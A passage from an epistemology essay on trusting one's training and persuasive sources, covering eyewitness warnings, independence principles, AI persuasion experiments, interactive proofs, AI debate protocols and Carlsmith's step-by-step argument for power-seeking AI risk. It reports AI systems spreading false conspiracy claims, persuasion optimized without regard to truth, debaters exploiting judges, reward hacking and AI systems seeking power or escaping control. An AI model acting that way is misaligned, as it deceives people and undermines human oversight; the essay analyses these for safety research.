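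De Benedetto and Peruzzi also think that such an established practice challenges philosophers who deny higher-order defeat, although they don't expect it to convince them. It probably shouldn't, because cross-examination casts doubt on the witness, while the verdict depends on what the jury believes. A juror who hears that the witness was drunk learns that a source was faulty, much as she might learn that a thermometer was broken. Steadfast philosophers can agree that she should trust the testimony less. Only the witness is in Aisha's position, since he may leave the court as certain as ever of what he remembers.

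Jurors sometimes get a warning about their own judgment. Since *Turnbull*, English judges have had to give juries a special direction in cases that depend on disputed eyewitness identification, including a reminder that a mistaken witness can be convincing. Jurors should therefore bear in mind that they may feel convinced by an identification whether or not it is correct, even if the witness was sober, honest and standing under a good light.

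## Standards learned from the source

Jurors warned about eyewitnesses at least know what to watch for. The bridge reader would be worse off if she had learned everything she knows about dangerous cracks from a handbook the ferry company wrote. Suppose she learned from it to measure a crack, work out how fast it has grown and assume it will keep growing at that rate, but not that a crack may slow down when it reaches a part of the girder under less strain. She checks the consultant's piece with this method, carefully and with no stake in the answer, and finds nothing wrong. But the consultant used the same method, so she would miss any error it led him to make.

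The earlier formula for an argument that has passed a check, f(1 − c) / (1 − fc), shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an argument has a 0.30 chance of a flaw. A reader trained elsewhere catches 80% of flawed arguments, so an argument that passes still has a 0.08 chance of a flaw. A reader trained by the source catches only 30%, which leaves a 0.23 chance. The table applies these figures to 1,000 arguments, assuming that neither reader rejects a sound one and that the reader trained elsewhere also catches 80% of the flawed arguments that the other reader misses.

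| Who has checked the argument | Flawed arguments that pass | All arguments that pass | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| One reader trained by the source | 210 | 910 | 0.23 |
| Ten such readers, all with the same blind spots | 210 | 910 | 0.23 |
| One reader trained elsewhere | 60 | 760 | 0.08 |
| One reader of each kind | 42 | 742 | 0.06 |

The training may still have done her some good. If she would have caught only 10% of flawed arguments without it, her approval would have left a 0.28 chance of a flaw. But she thinks she catches 80% and so puts the chance at 0.08, which is dangerous. Practising on the handbook's exercises won't correct that estimate, because its authors chose the mistakes in them. At worst, her check was worthless, and the chance of a flaw is still 0.30.

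### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Someone who is told that a handbook is unreliable can't settle the matter by consulting that handbook. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), states a principle he calls Independence for doubts raised by another person's disagreement. When someone decides how far to trust the other person's opinion about a claim, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion about it. Otherwise a layperson could dismiss any number of experts by saying, "I'm right, so they must be wrong, so their disagreement doesn't matter." The same principle covers other doubts about a person's reasoning, including doubts about her teachers.

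Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes people ignore good evidence. He also finds calibration too lenient on bad reasoning. In one of his cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Two people who regard each other as equally reliable assess it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. On the view that they should split the difference, 0.8 seems to be an acceptable credence, even though both of them misjudged the evidence. Two students of the same bad handbook could reassure each other in the same way.

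Christensen gives much the same reply as he gave about calibration: responding properly to another person's opinion doesn't make up for earlier mistakes, so the original evidence still counts against both of them. He also points out that learning that a reliable friend got the same answer to a sum should make one more confident in it, but noticing one's own answer should not. For the bridge reader, agreement from a friend who learned from the same handbook falls between these two cases. The friend may catch a slip in her arithmetic but will repeat any mistake the handbook taught them both.

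His strongest reply is that everyone sometimes has to set good reasoning aside. Suppose the two friends who split a restaurant bill agree that the total is $71.20. With the tip, each owes $43, rounded up to the nearest dollar, and no further fact could make it $45. So if a diner gives her correct calculation its full weight, nothing can lower her confidence in it, not even her friend's different answer or her record of slips in mental arithmetic. Kelly himself came to accept that disagreement should sometimes lower a person's confidence. Anyone who accepts this must discount the original reasoning to some extent, and has the same difficulty saying how much.

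Independence allows people to use facts *about* their reasoning. A diner who has worked out her share on paper, checked it with a calculator and got $43 every time may stay confident when her friend says $45. She can argue that two people this careful would hardly ever disagree, and that she knows she isn't joking or drunk but can't be as sure about her friend. She could have planned this argument before seeing the bill. The bridge reader can also count her checks, but ten checks by the handbook's method are much weaker evidence than three by different methods.

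Christensen has another example that suits her situation. Each person owns a different almanac. Of these, 99% are right 98% of the time, and the rest, from a publisher who does no research, are right 1% of the time. If the owner of one almanac looks up 17 facts and a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on every one, one of the two books is almost certainly from the bad publisher. She can conclude that it is the stranger's if she already has excellent reason to trust her own publisher. But if her only reason is a notice inside her almanac saying how reliable it is, and she knows nothing else about either book, she should think hers is just as likely to be the bad one as the stranger's. Members of a school of thought who disagree with outsiders about everything are in the same position if they have only the school's word that its methods are good.

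### Two versions of the demand

Independence doesn't say what someone should believe if, having set the disputed reasoning aside, she finds little evidence either way about her reliability. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, compares two answers:

1. Revise a belief to the extent that you *lack* good independent reason to think you are not mistaken about such matters.
2. Revise it to the extent that you *have* good independent reason to think you are mistaken.

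According to Vavova, White suspects in *You just believe that because* (2010) that the first principle lies behind the worry people feel when they learn what caused their beliefs. He distrusts the principle because sceptics have long used it to argue that nobody knows anything. A person who wonders whether her whole experience is an illusion can't appeal to her eyes, her memory or her reasoning, since the illusion would affect them all. With no independent reason to trust them, she would have to give up nearly everything she believes. White concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within".

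Vavova thinks he gave up on independence too quickly, because the second principle avoids this result. Nobody has independent evidence that they are living in an illusion, so the principle does not require them to revise their beliefs. Christensen also chooses the second principle, after imagining a man in a foil hat who says Elvis told him from a waffle that only people with foil hats can think straight. The man disputes so many of a passer-by's beliefs that she has hardly anything left to judge him by, so the first principle would require her to take him seriously.

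The second principle still applies in ordinary cases. Vavova describes an experiment in which participants watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. One participant becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell her that hidden images in the video made half the participants read the data that way, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reply that, since pets do help, she must have been in the other half. The experimenters might conceivably have been manipulated too, but they have no evidence of it, whereas she has evidence of a one in two chance that she was.

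Everyone learned their standards from someone, so merely having had a teacher gives the bridge reader no such evidence. The ferry company's stake in the closure does give her some, and so would finding that other handbooks have a chapter on cracks that stop growing. Not everything she learned from the company is suspect. Vavova imagines a philosopher who wonders whether his Oxford teachers swayed him on a question about meaning. To judge this, he may use what he learned in an Oxford psychology class about the influence of charismatic teachers, as long as it doesn't depend on his view about meaning. Similarly, the bridge reader may use arithmetic from the handbook to test what it says about cracks.

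### When too little is left

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that people can set aside only so much of their own thinking. Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the care of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion. If Ann set those views aside too, Elga argues, there would be no fact about what she thinks of Beth's reliability on such questions. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she relies on her moral outlook to decide whether good mathematicians make good moral judges.

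He compares this with someone who knows about Jennifer Lopez from meeting her and from tabloids. We can sensibly ask what that person thinks of Lopez setting aside the tabloids, but not setting aside the belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. Christensen doubts that Ann's case is so extreme, since she may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to revise shrinks gradually as the disagreement widens.

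On either account, the more completely a source has shaped someone's outlook, the fewer independent grounds she has for finding fault with it. Elga's view implies that if Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions, Beth's disagreement should make Ann *more* confident. This is uncomfortable, because members of a closed sect could say the same about everyone outside it. They would be wrong to treat a lack of independent grounds for doubt as a sign that their beliefs are true. Vavova says explicitly that her principle does not address doubts that cover everything a person believes.

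Few real schools of thought control that much. Imagine a school of financial forecasters that teaches its students to expect a stock market crash within a year. It also teaches them to reason about markets by looking for long historical cycles, distrusting official statistics and treating other economists' calm as a sign of danger. A student checks the argument for a crash by these standards and finds it excellent. When an outside economist rejects the argument, the student takes the economist's calm as further support for it. Critics make a similar charge against the communities that recruit people to work on AI risk.

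Vavova's first principle would require the student to give up the forecast unless she had independent reason to trust her training, but it would require the same of the outside economist. Under the second, the student has to look for signs of error without using the cycles, the distrust of statistics or the rule about calm. She can still compare the school's past forecasts with what happened. If the school has predicted a crash every year for twelve years and only one has come, she has good reason to doubt both the forecast and the standards by which she judged it. If the school predicted the last three crashes and raised no false alarms, she has good reason to trust it, even though it taught her everything she knows about markets.

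Elga's limit begins to apply if the school also teaches that eleven other crashes did happen and that governments hid them. The record is then part of the dispute, so she has to rely on evidence such as her own savings and her neighbours' jobs. She can also ask how likely such a cover-up would have seemed to her before she joined.

### Endorsers who share a teacher

Suppose the student takes comfort from the hundred other graduates who expect a crash. Alvin Goldman discussed such cases in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, he argued, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. For a second person's endorsement to add weight once someone knows of the first, it has to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false:

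P(second endorses | first endorses, true) > P(second endorses | first endorses, false)

A follower who repeats everything the teacher says is certain to endorse a claim whether it is true or false, so the endorsement adds no evidence. But a follower doesn't have to be completely independent to add some. Suppose the teacher's word has brought a student's credence to 0.70, and one graduate accepts 90% of the teacher's true claims but only 50% of the false ones. This graduate's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the student's credence to 0.81. Elga accepts that 99 equally good judges who agree should overwhelm one person's opinion, but he has in mind people who assessed the question independently.

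David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers who check nothing may still have chosen their teacher carefully. Suppose half of all teachers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, so that a claim from an unknown teacher deserves a credence of 0.70. If a follower would join 60% of the good teachers and 20% of the bad ones, learning that she joined this teacher raises the probability that the teacher is good to 75% and the credence in the claim to 0.80.

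Coady is right that such a follower adds weight. The follower's endorsement satisfies Goldman's inequality because she is more likely to be following a teacher who is right. But all the extra evidence concerns the teacher, so however many such followers there are, the credence can't exceed 0.90, the accuracy of a good teacher. The followers add nothing if they came to the school by chance and learned there how to recognise a good teacher.

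### Partial remedies

A reader may have some reason to worry about her training, but not enough to give up what she believes. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can give people a reason to act on the worry while keeping the belief. The bridge reader could take several steps, each of which would make a different part of her judgment independent of the source.

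| Remedy | What it makes independent | What may still depend on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | The judgment of whether the argument is good | The choice of reviewers |
| Predictions with known results | The standard of success | The choice of what to predict |
| Formal tools, such as proof checkers | The check on each inference | The premises and their translation |
| Reconstruction from rival premises | The starting assumptions | The choice of conclusion to aim for |

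Outside reviewers help most if they know the subject. If the reader trained by the source has already approved the argument, approval from a second reader who catches 80% of the remaining flawed arguments reduces the chance of a flaw from 0.23 to 0.06, while approval from a newcomer who catches 10% reduces it only to 0.21. But the people who know a subject best often learned it from the same teachers. A school that picks its own reviewers may also favour people who share its standards, since those are the people it considers competent.

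Predictions avoid this problem because the girder will crack or hold regardless of what anyone learned from a handbook. They work best when someone outside the school helps choose the questions and everyone agrees beforehand what would count as failure. If the handbook's method has correctly predicted the growth of fifty other cracks, the reader can trust it without knowing why it works. But a good record over one year is weaker support for a forecast about the next five, especially if cracks tend to slow down later.

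Formal tools are the most reliable remedy, but they address the narrowest problem. A spreadsheet will divide 9 millimetres by 2 millimetres a year correctly for the ferry company and for its rivals, but it can't test whether the crack will keep growing at that rate. To test that assumption, she could ask an engineer who rejects the handbook's method to estimate the bridge's life from the loads on it and the strength of the steel. If that estimate is also about five years, a fault in the handbook's method no longer undermines the conclusion. The engineer should not know the consultant's figure beforehand, because someone who knows the expected answer can usually find reasonable assumptions that lead to it.

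## Persuaders optimized to convince, including AI systems

A reader with sound standards can still meet someone who is much better at arguing than she is at judging arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) begins *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* with a friend's complaint that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which the friend meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when they dislike it. Alexander thinks most people are better off without this skill.

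He learned this from fringe books on ancient history. Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, had argued that near-collisions between planets caused the disasters in ancient myths, and that historians had misdated whole centuries. Alexander found him convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted Velikovsky and one another. At most one of them could be right, so being convinced had misled Alexander nearly every time. He decided to ignore the feeling of being convinced in that field and keep his earlier beliefs. He adapted his name for this policy from psychology, where learned helplessness means giving up after repeated failure.

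The arithmetic supports him, at least against a skilled persuader. The figures here are invented, and the reader starts with a credence of 0.5.

| Who is arguing | True claims that convince her | False claims that convince her | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary author | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A skilled persuader | 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |

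A skilled persuader is also better at arguing for true claims, but she convinces the reader of false claims nearly as often, so the reader's being convinced is almost no evidence that a claim is true. If a persuader who succeeds with 95% of true claims fails to convince the reader of one, though, that claim is probably false.

Often she won't know which kind of author she is reading. If half of all authors are skilled persuaders and an argument convinces her, she should give its conclusion a probability of 63%. She should also raise her probability that the author is a skilled persuader from 50% to 64%, since skilled persuaders convince her more often.

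The policy also blocks conclusions that are surprising but true. Suppose she thinks a claim is only 5% likely, and three ordinary authors, whose errors are independent, each convince her of it. Her credence should rise to 77%. Three skilled persuaders should raise it only to 7%, and if she treats everyone as a skilled persuader, she will stop at 7% in both cases. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, was as much an outsider as Velikovsky when he argued in 1912 that continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A layperson who ignored all convincing outsiders would have been right to dismiss Velikovsky, but would also have been wrong about Wegener for half a century. Alexander limits his own policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

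How much the reader should trust her own conviction therefore depends on how often this persuader convinces people of false claims. That is a fact about the argument's origin, and she can't learn it by rereading the argument.

### Champions and canvassers

AI systems make such success rates easier to study, because experimenters can tell the same system to argue for either side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in points, compared with people who chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

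| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After these sessions, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

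The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted most of the variation in how much they changed people's views.

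The experiments can't show whether people were more easily persuaded of better policies, because the experimenters assigned the positions and had no standard for which were correct. They did check the accuracy of individual claims, and found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with attitude change as accurate ones. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are correlations, but they suggest that participants rarely penalised false claims.

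The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Among participants in the first three experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Waiting before acting on an argument would therefore protect a reader from much of a persuader's influence, but it might weaken the influence of good arguments just as much, because people forget sound reasons too.

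### Selection for persuasiveness

In that study, the AI systems followed instructions to persuade with information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had also optimized systems directly for success at persuading. They ran experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They used another AI system to assess 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

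One of their methods comes close to the definition of an optimized persuader. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless of whether it was true. For the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

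Other changes had larger effects. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, with 30% of them, or about seven, inaccurate. The average was under 6 claims, with 16% of them, or about one, inaccurate.

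The false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims. When the experimenters told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, so lies don't seem to persuade better than facts. Making many claims does persuade, and systems pushed to make more of them get more wrong. This is slightly reassuring about the persuader's motives, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell which claims are wrong.

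### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Conspiracy theories provide a better test of whether persuasion tracks truth, because most of them are false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI system could durably reduce belief in them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether such conversations could also increase belief. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

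| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, models that were allowed to lie moved people about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones. Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, but a pooled analysis of all four experiments found higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories.

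Very large changes of mind did provide some evidence that the model was right. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If we treat all the theories as false, a shift that large is about 2.3 times as likely when the model is right. It would raise a listener's probability that the model is right from 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the invented persuader and 0.80 for the ordinary author. The estimate applies only to one model and to people who were undecided at the start.

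The third row of the table shows that a persuader's instructions matter. When told to be accurate, the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it was less effective than without that instruction, but it still raised belief, mostly by choosing true facts that supported the wrong conclusion. In the first two experiments, conversations in the most accurate quarter also raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each claim would not have protected those participants, just as confirming the consultant's crack measurements would not reveal a missing repair contract.

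The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose conversation was supposed to raise it. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may behave differently. But a listener who couldn't check the claims would have good reason to ask which system had made them.

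Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, and afterward they believed the theory about 6 points less than at the start. A correction helps only when someone knows it is needed and provides it.

### Interactive proofs

In all these experiments, the persuader chose what to say. In interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the listener (the verifier) can ask the person making the claim (the prover) questions that a liar can't prepare for.

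Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a stranger claims to be able to tell them apart. The man holds one in each hand and shows them to the stranger. He then puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The stranger has to say whether the man swapped them. If the stranger can tell the balls apart, he will be right every time. If he can't, nothing he sees depends on the coin, so he will be right half the time, however clever he is. His chance of guessing twenty rounds correctly is less than one in a million.

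An interactive proof needs two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. Soundness distinguishes interactive proofs from ordinary persuasion. The skilled persuader convinced the reader of 85% of false claims, but here every possible prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so for a false claim. If the man had thought the stranger's claim only 0.1% likely, twenty correct answers should take him above 99.9%, without his needing to know who the stranger is or what the stranger stands to gain.

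The guarantee depends on the procedure, though, and a mirror behind the man would ruin it by letting the stranger see him swap the balls. It also covers only the claim that the procedure tests. The test can show that the stranger can tell the balls apart, but not that their colours differ, because the stranger might have noticed a scratch on one. A Lean proof likewise guarantees only the statement that Lean checks.

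Within those limits, interactive proofs are surprisingly powerful. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use them to check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time. They include working out who would win certain board games with perfect play.

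### Debate between AI systems

Most claims people argue about are not defined exactly enough for a verifier to test. For such questions, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another format in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides which is right. They hoped that a weak judge could supervise much stronger systems because it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

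*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a long piece of software. One system writes it, and a second claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on an existing code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that this documentation is for a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

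In theory, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and argue as well as possible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of what the debaters say. A sound interactive proof system protects the judge from a single dishonest prover, but a debate does so only if an opponent is able and willing to expose the lie. It gives her no protection if both debaters want her to believe the same falsehood.

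Early trials of debate gave mixed results, according to a survey in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and that it worked better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. Later studies found less benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters could, so part of the early success may have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from the judge assessing arguments better.

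### Flaws that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes described a more basic problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that everyone knows the argument contains a flaw but nobody can find it. Barnes and her colleagues saw this tactic arise on its own in their experiments with debate.

For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor between 2 and 10, none between 11 and 20, and so on up to 90. The opponent can refute this by pointing to the range from 81 to 90, which contains the factor 83. But suppose the number is instead the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the debater's ranges must contain a factor, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. The honest opponent can't tell the judge which step is wrong, so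 the dishonest debater wins.

The example also provides a defence of Alexander against the common assumption that someone who can't say what is wrong with an argument has to accept it. The honest opponent can't name the faulty step but is right to reject the argument, because the Miller–Rabin test provides separate evidence against its conclusion. The same reply is much weaker from someone who has no separate evidence and simply dislikes the conclusion.

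Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to deal with this problem. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the answer is to be right, and how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller subclaims.
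4. They repeat this until a human can judge the last subclaim directly.

The prover earns points when the estimator's first estimate agrees with the prover's answer, and later for showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent or wrong. In the prime example, the estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and give each of ten ranges a 10% chance of containing its smaller factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't improve on these estimates and will gain very little whichever range it picks. An obscure argument is no longer an advantage, because the prover now has to find a specific mistake in the estimates.

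Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. The computing power needed rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, so there must be few of them. For an honest prover to win, two more assumptions are needed: the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly, and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

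Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two thirds of them do. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The careless author's twenty-step argument is much less stable, because a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the argument fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obscure false ones. An honest prover then has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, which may not exist.

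The guarantee also assumes that the human judges the last subclaim correctly and that training leads both systems to play well. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Debate with real judges in 2026

Real judges have their own beliefs and make mistakes. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

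The improvement is evidence for debate, but it is modest. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, and the debate group's accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than 8 points above 50%. The 507 participants were also divided among five conditions, so each result rests on far fewer people. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for confident ones, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

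Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its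 disagreement as testimony and summarize it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge who only notes who disagrees with whom gets no benefit from an argument she could have checked.

They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit.

Developers can also use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses even as their accuracy in mathematics improved. A debater that wins by exploiting the judge has become an optimized persuader, so the debate format has to be hard to exploit as well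 as informative.

### When to ask for a check

Suppose the ferry company replaces its consultant with an AI system, which sends the bridge reader 37 claims and convinces her. Her credence that the bridge was unsafe had been 0.50, and if the system is as good as the skilled persuader, it should now be 0.53. She could spend a week checking the claims, or she could ask for a load test, where engineers drive heavy lorries onto the bridge and measure how far it bends. If 90% of unsafe bridges and 10% of sound ones fail such a test (again, invented figures), a failure would raise her credence to 0.90 without the argument and 0.91 with it, so the argument and the company behind it would hardly matter.

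A reader should ask for a test of a claim when its source may owe its success to persuasiveness rather than accuracy, and when there is a test that false claims seldom pass. A formal proof, a prediction with a date or a measurement that someone else can repeat may qualify. The reader or someone independent should choose the test, because a persuader could choose one that favors his own claim. For a short argument by an ordinary author, the reader's own inspection may be enough, and demanding a test every time would make her miss true claims that are impractical to test.

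Some claims have no such test, or none that will give a result before she has to decide. She then has to weigh the argument, but she can ask for the few claims on which the conclusion depends and refuse to read the rest, since the AI systems lost their lead over human debaters when they had to be brief. She can also find one capable critic whom the company didn't choose, and check whether the critic's objections are right instead of just noting that the critic disagrees.

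If a check would be easy and the company refuses it, the refusal is evidence too, because the company probably expects a bad result. If no check is possible, the company's failure to offer one isn't evidence either way, and her credence should stay close to where it was before the 37 claims arrived.

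## The argument for AI existential risk, step by step

Only the catastrophe itself could show conclusively that AI will permanently take power from humanity, so readers have to judge the risk beforehand by weighing the argument for it. This is easier when the author states each premise separately, as Carlsmith (2021) does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction would qualify, and so might a permanent loss of human control.

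The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He worries that a system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to seek power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any goal.

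| Premise, by 2070 | Kind of claim | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Forecast about technology | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Claim about economics | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Claim about engineering | 40% | 21% |
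| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Forecast about engineering and institutions | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | Forecast about a conflict | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Conceptual and moral claim | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The figures are out of date, since Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10% in May 2022. His note gives only the new total, but raising each of the first five probabilities by between 6 and 12 percentage points would be enough to double the product. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

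### Multiplying a long chain

An AI catastrophe could happen even if some of Carlsmith's six premises are wrong. They must all hold for his particular story to come true, but having six of them is a weaker reason to doubt the conclusion than it would be if every step had to hold, as in the earlier twenty-step argument. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or a system might escape before anyone chose to deploy it. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios like these, and he leaves out others entirely, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

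The Alignment Newsletter accordingly described his 5% as a lower bound. The 5% is a lower bound only if his six probabilities are not too high. If the engineering premise had a probability of 10% instead of 40%, the product of the six would be 1.3%.

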